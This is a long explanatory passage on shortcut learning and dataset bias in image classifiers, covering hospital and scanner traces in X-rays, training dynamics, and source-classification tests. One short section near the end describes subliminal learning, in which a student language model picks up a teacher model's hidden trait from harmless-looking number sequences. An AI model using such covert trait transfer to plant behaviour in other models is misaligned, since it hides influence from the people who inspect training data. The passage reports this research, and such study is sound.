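The argument has a bigger gap when applied to dataset bias, because a gorilla is out of place in a lung scan, while a ruler or a slight tint is normal in a skin photograph. An experiment on fingerprints is a closer match to dataset bias. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked professional analysts and novices whether pairs of prints matched. For half of the participants, the researchers blended a large gorilla shape into one print of the last pair by thickening the print's ridges. Analysts learn to disregard ridge thickness because it varies with how hard a finger presses. Two of the 20 analysts noticed the gorilla, compared with nine of the 20 novices.

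The analysts judged 93% of the pairs correctly across the whole experiment, against 69% for the novices, and spent about twice as long on the final pair, so they were not careless. Robson and Tangen think the analysts missed the gorilla because of their expertise, which had taught them to ignore variation that does not help to match prints. The evidence is weak, since the difference between analysts and novices was no longer significant when the team counted only people who mentioned the gorilla before anyone asked. With a small gorilla at the edge of the print, analysts did no worse than novices.

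Radiologists, too, learn to ignore differences in exposure and contrast between machines, because these have nothing to do with the patient. If the parallel holds, experienced radiologists may have trouble noticing the traces that identify a scanner.

Useful cues can also lie outside the part of the image that a reviewer examines. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained and tested networks on about 93,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public Spanish collection. For all five conditions they studied, a network trained on whole X-rays did better on test images with the lungs blanked out than on images showing only the lungs. Some of this signal may be legitimate, since the heart and fluid around the lungs can still be visible. But even with a whole rectangle around the lungs blanked out in both training and testing, a network detected pneumonia with an AUC of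 0.74. Predictions from birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray reached only 0.60. A doctor checking for pneumonia has little reason to study the area outside that rectangle.

### Traces too small to see

Some differences between images are too small to see, however carefully a reviewer looks. JPEG compression, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of simple wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Two hospitals that use slightly different quality settings round these strengths by different amounts. Their images may look identical on a screen, but the rounding leaves regularities in the pixel values throughout each picture. Resizing has a similar effect because it blends several old pixels into each new one, which changes how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

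A computer can pick up such traces when a person can't because it can combine measurements from thousands of pixels. Suppose random noise makes the pixels in a plain background vary by 2.0 grey levels out of 256 on one scanner and 2.2 on another. Nobody could see the difference, but a patch of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 measurements, enough to estimate the noise to within about 0.014 levels if the pixels vary independently. The gap between the scanners is about fourteen times that error, so a single patch is enough to tell them apart.

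Liu and He considered whether their network succeeded with web photographs by detecting traces of compression or colour rounding, which people hardly notice. When they disrupted such traces by adding noise, blurring the pictures or shrinking them, the network did somewhat worse but still far better than guessing, so the traces were probably not its main cue. They may matter more in medical images, as Bissoto and colleagues suspected for skin photographs. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although networks can.

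### Twenty researchers and three photo collections

Liu and He also tested people, and removed some of these obstacles. They asked 20 volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning, to each sort 100 photographs by the collection they came from. The three collections were YFCC, which holds pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which hold pictures and captions from across the web. The volunteers had no time limit and could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, even in the middle of a decision.

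The volunteers averaged 45.4% accuracy, with a median of 44%, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Eleven scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and only two above 50%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better on average than the other six. Fifteen volunteers called the task difficult, and nobody called it easy.

Across 2,000 answers, people scored 12 percentage points above guessing, which is far too much to be luck, so they did notice something. But a person who recognised the source of only 18% of the photographs and guessed the rest would get the same score. By the same calculation, the network's score of 84.7% is equivalent to recognising 77%.

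The volunteers' descriptions of what they had looked for help to explain the gap:

| Collection | Cues that volunteers named |
|---|---|
| YFCC | people (six mentions), scenery (three), lifestyle, high resolution, natural lighting, weddings, clutter |
| CC | cartoons (two mentions), products, logos, furniture, animals, low resolution, bright colours, a single person |
| DataComp | white background (three mentions), products, text, a single item, logos, cartoons, advertisements, people |

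A few of these cues were useful, such as the white backgrounds in DataComp, which Liu and He single out as a simple bias that can raise a score above chance. Many other cues could not show which collection a photograph came from. "People" was the most popular cue for YFCC, but all three collections contain pictures of people. Different volunteers also gave the same cue for different collections. The lists for CC and DataComp both include cartoons, products, logos and a single person.

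A feature that occurs in every collection can still be informative if it is much more common in one than in the others. To know whether it was, the volunteers would have needed to know how often it occurred in each collection, but they had only their impressions from browsing. Some of the cues they named may have been illusory in the Chapmans' sense, but we can't tell because Liu and He did not count how often each one occurred.

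The volunteers could look at as many examples as they wanted, so too few examples can hardly have been the main problem. Their task was to find differences between the collections, so they weren't distracted by another one. The weakness of judgement by eye therefore probably explains much of the gap, and differences too faint or complicated for people to see probably explain some of the rest. Ordinary reviewers have a harder job because they are checking for bad images, and often nobody has told them to compare sources.

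The volunteers seem to have expected a network to do better than they could. Nine of the vision researchers estimated a network's accuracy before they learned the result. All nine said at least 60%, and seven said 80% or more.

### Comparing groups side by side

People do much better once they know what to look for. Hults and colleagues cite a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, in which neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Similarly, the inverted colours of Mount Sinai's Fujifilm X-rays were obvious once Zech's team had looked at the images with the departments in mind.

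Reviewers can create these conditions by grouping the images and viewing the groups side by side. Grouping by source often reveals more than grouping by diagnosis. At the two clinics, the warm tint appears in 91% of cancers and 38% of other lesions, but in all of clinic A's photographs and none of clinic B's. A page of thumbnails from each clinic would make the tint hard to miss. The reviewer can then look up how many of the cancer images came from each clinic.

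Average images make it easier to see cues that stay in one place, such as a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. A program makes an average image by taking the mean of each pixel over a group of images. If a pixel normally varies by 40 grey levels from one patient to the next, its average over 400 images varies by only 2. A marker that brightens the corner by 10 levels on average at one hospital would therefore stand out when that hospital's average image is compared with another's. This does not work for a ruler that can lie anywhere in the frame, because averaging smears it out.

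To find out whether rulers appear more often in one group, somebody should count them in a random sample from each group, without knowing the diagnosis or the source, so that expectations cannot influence the result. Sorting the images without counting may not be enough. In *A Rule Analysis of Judgments of Covariation Between Events*, instructions to sort the observations did not make people's judgements more accurate, although training in the idea of an association affected how well they did. In *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, people who sampled cases for themselves made more moderate judgements of an association than people who were given the frequencies. A reviewer who has browsed a few hundred images may therefore underestimate an association that would be clear from a table of four counts.

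Checking images one at a time is a good way to find blurred pictures and wrong diagnoses. But even a side-by-side comparison does little to reveal differences in compression and noise, and shrinking the images to fit on one page can erase those differences. Reviewers have to measure compression and noise in the original files, for example by calculating the noise in a patch of plain background, and then compare the averages for each source.

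## Why a network trained on all the data finds it

To test a cue, a reviewer has to think of it, count how often it appears and compare the groups. Training does the equivalent for every pattern the network can compute. It changes each weight, or adjustable number, according to how well that weight's pattern correlates with the label across the whole dataset, even if no one has thought of the pattern.

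### The source is part of the best answer

Most disease detectors are trained to minimize a measure of error called cross-entropy loss. When the network gives an image a probability p of disease, the loss is −log p if the patient has the disease and −log(1 − p) if not. Among images with the same cues, the average loss is lowest when p equals the fraction that come from patients with the disease.

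Bayes' rule shows what that share depends on. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of health. For an image with findings f from source a:

log [p(disease | f, a) / p(healthy | f, a)] = log [p(f | disease, a) / p(f | healthy, a)] + log [p(disease | a) / p(healthy | a)]

The log-odds of disease equal the evidence from the findings plus the source's prior log-odds, meaning the log-odds before anyone looks at the findings. This prior depends only on the prevalence of the disease at the source.

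In the pneumonia study, prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, which gives prior odds of 0.52 and 0.012. Knowing the hospital therefore changes the odds by a factor of about 43. The same lesion had different probabilities of cancer at the two skin clinics for the same reason, though the factor was smaller.

A network can lower its loss by identifying each patient's hospital, even without any medical evidence. If it predicted the overall pneumonia rate of 10.3% for every patient in the two hospitals, its average loss would be 0.33. Predicting the rate at each patient's own hospital would reduce the loss by a third, to 0.22.

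The best predictor for the pooled data therefore uses the source whenever the image reveals it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, from the identity that Jones and Glocker use. This predictor has the lowest possible error on the mixture it was trained on, but it can fail on images from a new source.

### Small pushes that add up over images

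The formula explains why the source is worth using, but a faint trace also has to stand out from everything else in the images. Suppose the network computes a number c for each photograph in the two-clinic collection, +1 for a warm tint and −1 for a neutral one, and adds w · c to the log-odds of cancer. Under cross-entropy loss, each photograph pushes the weight w by an amount proportional to

(y − p) · c

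where y is 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise. At the start, the network might give every photograph the overall cancer rate, 0.22. The 200 warm cancers then push w up by 0.78 each, and the 480 neutral harmless lesions push it up by 0.22 each. The 300 warm harmless lesions push it down by 0.22 each, and the 20 neutral cancers by 0.78 each. The total is 180, or an average of 0.18 per photograph, so w rises. A single photograph can push either way.

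More generally, suppose the pushes on a weight have an average m and vary around it by a typical amount s. Over n images, the shared part grows to n · m. The unrelated parts mostly cancel and grow only to about s · √n. The ratio between them is

(m / s) · √n

For the tint, m/s is about 0.48, so the ratio is 4.8 after 100 photographs. For a much fainter cue with m/s = 0.01, the ratio is 0.1 after 100 photographs, far too small to notice, and 1 after 10,000. After a million photographs it is 10, which would stand out even among many thousands of patterns that match the label by chance.

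Here n is the number of different images. Training on the same images again repeats their chance associations along with the real ones, which is how a network overfits. The ratio describes only the start of training, because the pushes shrink as the predictions improve. Still, it means that collecting more images from the same sources makes a faint trace easier to learn.

### Small differences that add up within an image

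Weak evidence also adds up across the pixels of one image. Suppose each pixel is slightly brighter on one scanner than on another, by δ standard deviations of its normal variation. Averaging k independent pixels reduces the random variation by a factor of √k, so the averages for the two scanners differ by δ · √k standard deviations. If both scanners are equally common and the cutoff is halfway between them, the share of images assigned to the right scanner is

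accuracy = Φ(δ · √k / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. With δ = 0.05, a single pixel gives the right answer 51% of the time. With 10,000 independent pixels, the averages are 5 standard deviations apart and the accuracy is 99.4%.

Real pixels are not independent, because a bright part of an image usually has bright pixels all around it. If every pair of pixels has a correlation ρ, then k pixels provide only as much information about the average as

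k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, the 10,000 pixels are worth 99, and the accuracy falls to about 60%. Adding pixels would hardly help, since the number can never exceed 100. In real images, the correlation is strong between neighbours and weaker at a distance, so the exact loss varies.

How much the correlation matters also depends on the form of the trace. Natural differences in brightness can easily hide the effect of a scanner that brightens the whole image. But if the scanner brightens half of the pixels and darkens the other half in a fixed, fine pattern, subtracting one half from the other removes the variation that all pixels share and keeps the trace. The accuracy is then above 99% again, even with ρ = 0.01. Compression and resizing leave fine patterns of this kind.

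Most image networks are well suited to collecting such evidence. Their early layers apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, and later layers combine the results, so a few weights can draw on thousands of pixels. A network with only about 7,000 parameters could tell Liu and He's photo collections apart with accuracy well above chance.

### Why an easy cue can beat a better one

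The arithmetic so far suggests that a network will weigh the source and the medical findings by how informative each is. In many experiments, however, networks rely on the easier cue far more than its informativeness justifies. The explanations are hard to compare, partly because the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out.

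One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. They gave small networks a simple feature that could classify 95% of the examples correctly, along with complex features that could each classify all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

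The team found the same preference in pictures that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change their answers, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such evidence comes from partly artificial datasets, where features are easier to define.

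Gradient starvation is one possible reason the better feature might never catch up. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The push on every weight includes the factor (y − p). Once an easy cue lets the network give a healthy patient a 1% probability of disease, that image pushes the other weights only a fiftieth as hard as it did when p was 50%, so it does little to help the network learn anything else.

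Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for a simplified network with two linked features. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

so strengthening one feature reduces the response to the other. They also trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, while deliberate label errors limited shape to 75%. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test set with the colours mostly reversed.

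That failure alone is weak evidence for starvation, because colour was the better cue in training. The team got stronger evidence by penalising very confident outputs, which keeps (y − p) from vanishing. The test score rose to 68.4%, and the network still used colour but had learned shape as well. However, the team tuned the penalty using the reversed images.

Starvation is probably only part of the explanation for the hospital data. Replacing the overall pneumonia rate with each hospital's own rate would reduce the average size of (y − p) only from 0.18 to 0.14, because the diagnosis of most Mount Sinai patients remains uncertain even when the hospital is known. Starvation should be much stronger when nearly all the diseased images come from one source.

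In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They used artificial data to vary each property independently and compare a network's reliance on the cue with that of the statistically best classifier. Networks preferred a sufficiently available cue to a more predictive one, and this preference was stronger in deeper networks.

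A mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network gives a rule for the trade-off between a cue's availability and its predictivity. Each cue has an availability a and a number μ that rises with its predictivity, and the network relies more on the cue with the larger product a · μ. By this rule, if one cue is 90% predictive, a cue four times as available needs to be only about 63% predictive to outweigh it. The rule comes from several approximations, so the 63% figure is a rough estimate.

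Size can make a feature of an image more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a standard network favoured the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In bird photographs, networks also relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and removing parts of the background or its colour reduced the effect. A scanner trace that covers the whole image may be highly available for the same reason, though the researchers did not test scanners.

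In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why networks use shortcuts even when another feature determines the label completely. In that case, the log-odds formula gives no reason to use the shortcut. Their simplest example has 1,000 training cases with 300 numbers each. One number is the label itself, coded as +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and has the same sign as the label in 90% of cases. The other 298 are random noise. A linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, classified every training case correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on a test set where the shortcut was wrong in 90% of cases.

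The explanation lies in the solution that training approaches when many would work. For a linear model that can fit all its training data, cross-entropy training tends towards the smallest weights w that satisfy

yᵢ · (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training case i

where yᵢ is now +1 or −1 and xᵢ is the list of numbers for the case. A weight of 0.1 on the large shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature, so the shortcut is cheap. It gives the wrong answer for about 100 training cases, but the model can fit these by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues proved that when such exceptions are rare and there are enough noise values, the smallest solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature.

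### Where the explanations disagree

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias cannot explain their example, because both features are equally simple, and that it does not explain why networks fail to learn the better feature later. They also found that a key assumption of the gradient starvation proof does not hold in their example, although the penalty on confident outputs still works there. They think the penalty works because it encourages the network to be about equally confident on all examples, which is hard to do with a shortcut that fails on some of them.

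Hermann and colleagues found linear models almost free of shortcut bias, while Puli and colleagues' linear model failed badly. The results probably differ because Hermann's data contained only the two features, with no extra noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. Real images contain plenty of such noise.

The effect of a network's size is less clear. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), larger networks relied less on shortcuts, and networks relied more on them when the task was harder. This seems to contradict Hermann's result for deeper networks, but the two studies used different tasks. When the real feature needs a complicated boundary, a small network may be unable to learn it. On COVID-19 X-rays, simple models and large networks failed in much the same way.

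None of these theories is needed to explain why a network uses the hospital at all to predict pneumonia, because the findings leave a lot of doubt and the hospital adds real information. The theories help explain why the network might rely on the hospital too much. They matter more for conditions that are easy to see, such as an enlarged heart.

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested such a case using real X-rays from PadChest with their original labels. They selected the images so that every X-ray of an enlarged heart was taken from front to back and every X-ray of a normal heart from back to front. The training loss fell normally, and the network scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern. When the team swapped the two views, accuracy dropped to about 40%. A network that used only the view would have scored close to zero, so this one probably used the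 heart as well. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because front-to-back X-rays make the heart look larger.

### How early networks learn shortcuts

The best theoretical support for the idea that networks learn shortcuts immediately comes from LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They studied a two-layer network whose inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers match, so neither of them predicts it alone. The third number is the shortcut and agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

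At each step early in training, the shortcut's weight grows by roughly

η · (|w| + θ)

where η is the step size and θ is the size of the starting weights. The real signal grows in a similar way, but the θ term is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. Both grow exponentially, and the shortcut has a large head start. After a short first phase, it determines nearly all the network's answers. It then suppresses the real signal for most of the remaining training, in much the way that gradient starvation describes.

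The proof requires the exceptions to become extremely rare as d grows. In simulations with more exceptions, some parts of the network learned the real signal after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. Real hospital data look more like these simulations. The rule "Mount Sinai means pneumonia" is wrong for about 19% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test X-rays, and the pooled network's AUCs within each hospital show that it did learn something about the disease.

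In experiments, networks also learn easy cues early in training. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured how many layers a network needs before its answer for an image settles. Shortcuts made the answers settle in early layers, and this was visible within two passes through the training data in all their experiments.

However, a planted cue did little harm if it was harder to learn than the real feature. The team made each image by stacking two pictures. The bottom one, a coat or a dress, was the real feature, and the top one was a cue that always matched it. When the cue was a handwritten 0 or 1, the network scored 99.95% on images of the same kind but only 50.75% with the top half blanked out. When the cue was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothing, the network still scored 98.95% with the top half blanked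 out.

Scanner traces may often be easy for a network to learn. According to research summarised in *Position* (2026), networks first learn differences in the average values of their inputs, then differences in how the values vary together, and later more complicated statistics. A tint changes the averages, and scanner noise changes how much pixels vary. A patch of pneumonia can appear in many places and shapes, so a network probably needs the more complicated statistics to recognise it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), networks trained on chest X-rays with artificial noise as a shortcut became overconfident in their first layers. When shortcuts were confined to one spot, the overconfidence appeared mainly in later layers.

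A network does not learn faint or complicated traces immediately. A cue with m/s = 0.01 needs about 90,000 images before its shared push is three times the random part. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) suggests that training all of a network's layers for longer may let it learn more shortcuts, so stopping early could sometimes help.

The amount of data can also change which cue a network uses. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression, where a more complex rule takes more bits to describe, and each image the rule predicts badly adds further bits. A rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a simpler one, but saves 0.1 bits per image, gives a shorter total once there are more than 100,000 images.

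One study trained networks on handwritten digits that carried two misleading cues, a simple colour and a complicated set of watermarks that differed between sources. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the shape of the digit. In a separate setting with watermarks, they relied on shape at first and switched to the watermarks as the dataset grew. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Adding more data from the same sources can therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another.

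### What changes when sources are merged

Within a single source, the prior log-odds are the same for every image, so adding them to every score doesn't change how the network ranks the patients. The pushes on a weight for the source also cancel. Since c is the same for every image, they add up to c times the sum of (y − p), which is zero once the average prediction equals the prevalence.

Merging sources changes this. For two sources of equal size, coded as +1 and −1, the average push at the start of training is

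m = (prevalence at A − prevalence at B) / 2

For the two skin clinics, this gives (0.40 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18, the same as the average calculated photograph by photograph. If the prevalences are equal, the push is zero, however easily the network can recognise the source. This fits the pneumonia experiment with balanced hospitals, where internal and external scores were almost the same.

Shortcuts based on portable machines or rulers can arise within a single source, without any merging. PadChest comes from one hospital, yet Zhang and colleagues created a strong shortcut just by choosing which of its X-rays to include. The same formulas apply, with the machine or the department in place of the hospital.

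Adding images from a second scanner to the training data can also make a network worse at recognising disease in images from that scanner. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) describes three X-rays of collapsed lungs from the scanner with the most uneven mix of diseased and healthy patients. A network trained on all the data gave the correct diagnosis unusually low probabilities for these images. A network trained only on images from another manufacturer's scanner classified them better. If few patients X-rayed on the same scanner as these three had a collapsed lung, the log-odds formula would predict this result, but three images are very little evidence.

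### Hidden traits in language models

Language models can also learn traits from data that looks harmless, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a "teacher" model was instructed to be obsessed with cats and then generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, although the numbers never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and an open model called Qwen2.5, and later work found it in Google's Gemma 3. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights to a model. As with dataset-level bias, no individual example looks suspicious, but the mechanism is different. A scanner shortcut is an association between a cue and a label,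 so networks with unrelated starting weights can all learn it from the same images. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed on reliably only when teacher and student started from the same or closely related weights. In that case, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, which also makes the student fond of cats.

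## Testing whether images reveal where they came from

A network can use the source of an image as a shortcut only if the image reveals it. Source classification tests for this. Researchers train a network to predict an image's source instead of the diagnosis, then check whether it can identify the source of images it wasn't trained on. Zech's team did this with the three hospital systems in the pneumonia study. In computer vision, the test is also called dataset classification or "Name That Dataset".

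If two sources supplied the same kinds of images in the same proportions, no classifier could do better than a coin flip. More precisely, the best possible classifier assigns each image x to the source where x is more common. For two sources A and B of equal size, its accuracy is

½ · Σₓ max(p(x | A), p(x | B))

where the sum runs over all possible images. This gives 0.5 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A real classifier can only do as well or worse, so its score on a large test set sets a lower limit on the difference between the sources. An accuracy of 85%, for example, means that the two sources overlap by at most 30%.

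### How to run the test

1. Choose the sources. Researchers usually compare hospitals or public datasets, but the scanner or department can matter more, as with the two departments at Mount Sinai.
2. Draw the same number of images from each source. With 900 images from one hospital and 100 from another, a classifier that always names the larger hospital is right 90% of the time. The diagnoses should also be balanced, because otherwise the classifier could recognise a hospital by its sicker patients.
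3. Process the images exactly as for the disease detector, with the same file format, size and cropping. The test then finds only traces that the detector could also learn.
4. Keep all images of a patient on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the network could recognise the patient and recall the hospital.
5. Train a network of the same kind as the disease detector and test it on unseen images, one at a time. With two sources and 1,000 test images, luck alone can move a guessing classifier's score by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so a score of 52% means very little.
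6. Run a control. Split a single source at random into fake sources, as Liu and He did, and repeat every step. The accuracy must fall to chance.

How closely to match the patients depends on the question. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) used 20 slides from each of four hospitals in a public breast-cancer collection, all from white women aged 60 to 79. A classifier cannot use sex or race to tell these hospitals apart, and age can help it only a little. Without this matching, a high score would still show that the images reveal the hospital, but the classifier might be relying on differences between the patients rather than the equipment.

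When patients have several images each, researchers should assign whole patients to the fake sources in the control. If some patients then end up in both the training and test data by mistake, the network can recognise them and predict their fake source, and a score above chance exposes the mistake. If researchers assign the images one by one, each patient's images are spread across the fake sources, so recognising the patient doesn't help. The control can then come out at chance even though the real test is flawed.

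### From 39% to 84.7%

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced the test using twelve photo collections from object recognition research. They took 1,000 training pictures from each and reduced every picture to simple measurements, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail or counts of edge patterns. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which collection each picture came from. The best version identified the correct collection for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as the training set grew.

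Some of this is unsurprising, because the collections had different purposes, with some concentrating on street scenes and others on single objects. To reduce this effect, Torralba and Efros cropped images from five of the collections to show only the cars. The classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, and another had a lot of racing cars.

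Car classifiers also performed worse outside the collection they were trained on. Their average precision, which measures how well they rank pictures with a car above pictures without one, fell from 53.4% on that collection to 27.5% on the others. The drop doesn't measure bias alone, because some collections are easier than others. A classifier trained to detect people using ImageNet, a large collection from search engines, scored higher on the other collections (33.9%) than on ImageNet itself (20.7%).

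Thirteen years later, Liu and He repeated the test with collections far larger and meant to be much more varied. Their 84.7% accuracy came from a network trained on a million pictures from each of YFCC, CC and DataComp and tested on 10,000 more from each. They tried all 20 ways of picking three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The lowest score, 62.8%, was for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both take their pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, so it makes sense that they are hard to separate.

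The standard network had 27 million parameters, but a version with only 7,000 still reached 72.4% accuracy. AlexNet, a network from 2012, reached 77.8%.

Accuracy also rose with the amount of training data, from 72.4% with 10,000 pictures per collection to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. In the random-split control, however, a network trained without random changes to the pictures could memorise 10,000 pictures per fake collection but failed to learn even the training set with 100,000. The rise in accuracy is therefore further evidence of real differences between the collections.

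Liu and He trained a new network for each of their tests with noisy, blurred and shrunken pictures. If they had altered only the test pictures, a drop in accuracy might just mean that the network had never seen such pictures before. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 78.1% with heavy blurring and 75.1% with heavy noise. It was 78.4% when the pictures were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and 68.4% at 32 by 32.

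Liu and He also tested a network trained only to fill in hidden parts of pictures, a form of self-supervised training, which needs no labels. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier to identify each picture's collection from its embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the picture. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2% when the network had trained on ImageNet and 78.4% when it had trained on the three collections. Training the whole network on the source labels gave 82.9%. So a network can pick up information about the source as a by-product of learning to represent pictures in general. This matters in medicine, where developers often take a pretrained network and add only a small classifier for the disease.

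### Shape, texture and content

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to separate the cues that might distinguish the same three collections. They reduced the pictures to one kind of information at a time, such as outlines or captions, and trained a new classifier on each version. Their classifier for the original pictures was 82.0% accurate, slightly below Liu and He's because it was trained for about a quarter as long.

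| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Broad patterns only | 70.4% |
| Map showing the type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| Long written caption | 66.1% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
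| Average colour | 48.5% |

Every version beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The figures don't add up to a total because the cues overlap. For instance, an outline of a car also reveals that the picture contains a car.

Local texture seems to be enough for most of the accuracy. When the team cut the pictures into 16-by-16-pixel squares and shuffled the squares, the accuracy hardly fell. Content clearly matters too, because captions alone, which contain no pixels, identified the collection about two thirds of the time. The captions describe many outdoor scenes and groups of people in YFCC, and many products on plain backgrounds in DataComp.

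One weakness of this evidence is that other networks produced the outlines, maps and captions from the original pictures, and image quality may have affected their output. If a network finds fewer objects in a blurry picture, the number of objects is a clue to the blur. The team got similar results with smaller versions of some of these networks, but that doesn't rule the problem out.

### Content or original size?

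Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the classifiers mostly detect the original size of the images, in pixels. Web collections contain pictures of different sizes, and researchers resize them all to 224 by 224 before training. A 100 by 100 picture looks soft after being enlarged, while a 640 by 640 picture stays sharp when shrunk. Since the original sizes differ between collections, these traces of resizing do too.

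Researchers trained three modern networks to identify whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp. The networks were 84% to 87% accurate, and most of their mistakes involved images of sizes common to several collections. The researchers then gave them 1,000 computer-generated textures with no content. At 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size typical of CC, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. This is good evidence that the networks respond to size, but it doesn't show how much they rely on size when classifying real photographs, because the textures gave them no other clues.

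Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each picture to 224 by 224, enlarged it back to its original size, and subtracted the result from the original. This left a "residual image" of the detail lost in resizing. Networks trained only on these residuals scored 88% to 89%, higher than on the pictures themselves.

However, residuals still contain some content. Resizing mainly destroys fine detail, so the edges of objects remain in the residual, and Zeng's team had already reached 79.2% with fine detail alone. The procedure also exaggerates differences in size, because a picture that was originally smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing and should leave a nearly blank residual. The experiment shows that residuals contain enough information to identify the collection, but not that a network trained on ordinary pictures relies on that information.

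Two-step resizing is a better test of whether the network relies on traces of a picture's original size. The team weakened these traces by shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points, to between 68% and 72%, which is still twice what guessing would give. Some of the drop may also come from lost content, since shrinking removes small objects and text. Liu and He shrank their pictures even further, to 64 by 64, and lost only about 6 points. They had a hundred times as many training pictures, which may have helped their network find other differences.

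Saleknia and Sabokrou also offer a new explanation for why more training data helps. They suggest that it gives the network a better estimate of the range of sizes in each collection. In their own analysis, though, 2,000 pictures were enough to estimate that range almost perfectly, while accuracy in Liu and He's experiments kept rising up to a million pictures. The explanation could still hold if a network needs many more pictures to learn to read size from the pixels.

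To measure differences in content alone, the team used clustering, which groups similar pictures without using source labels. They took embeddings from DINOv2, a self-supervised network whose training encourages it to ignore size and cropping, and used them to sort the pictures into three clusters. They then matched each cluster to a collection in the way that gave the highest accuracy. This matching was correct for 47% of pictures, close to the score of the human volunteers. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

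Clustering can miss the differences between collections because it follows the largest differences between pictures, which may not be the same. Suppose one collection contains only cats and another only dogs, and half of the photographs in each are indoors. An algorithm set to find two clusters might well separate indoor pictures from outdoor ones. It would then score 50% at telling the collections apart, although a person could tell them apart perfectly. The team found that the method can recover known categories with 70% to 84% accuracy on four standard benchmarks, but the pictures in those benchmarks differ mainly by category, such as aeroplanes and frogs.

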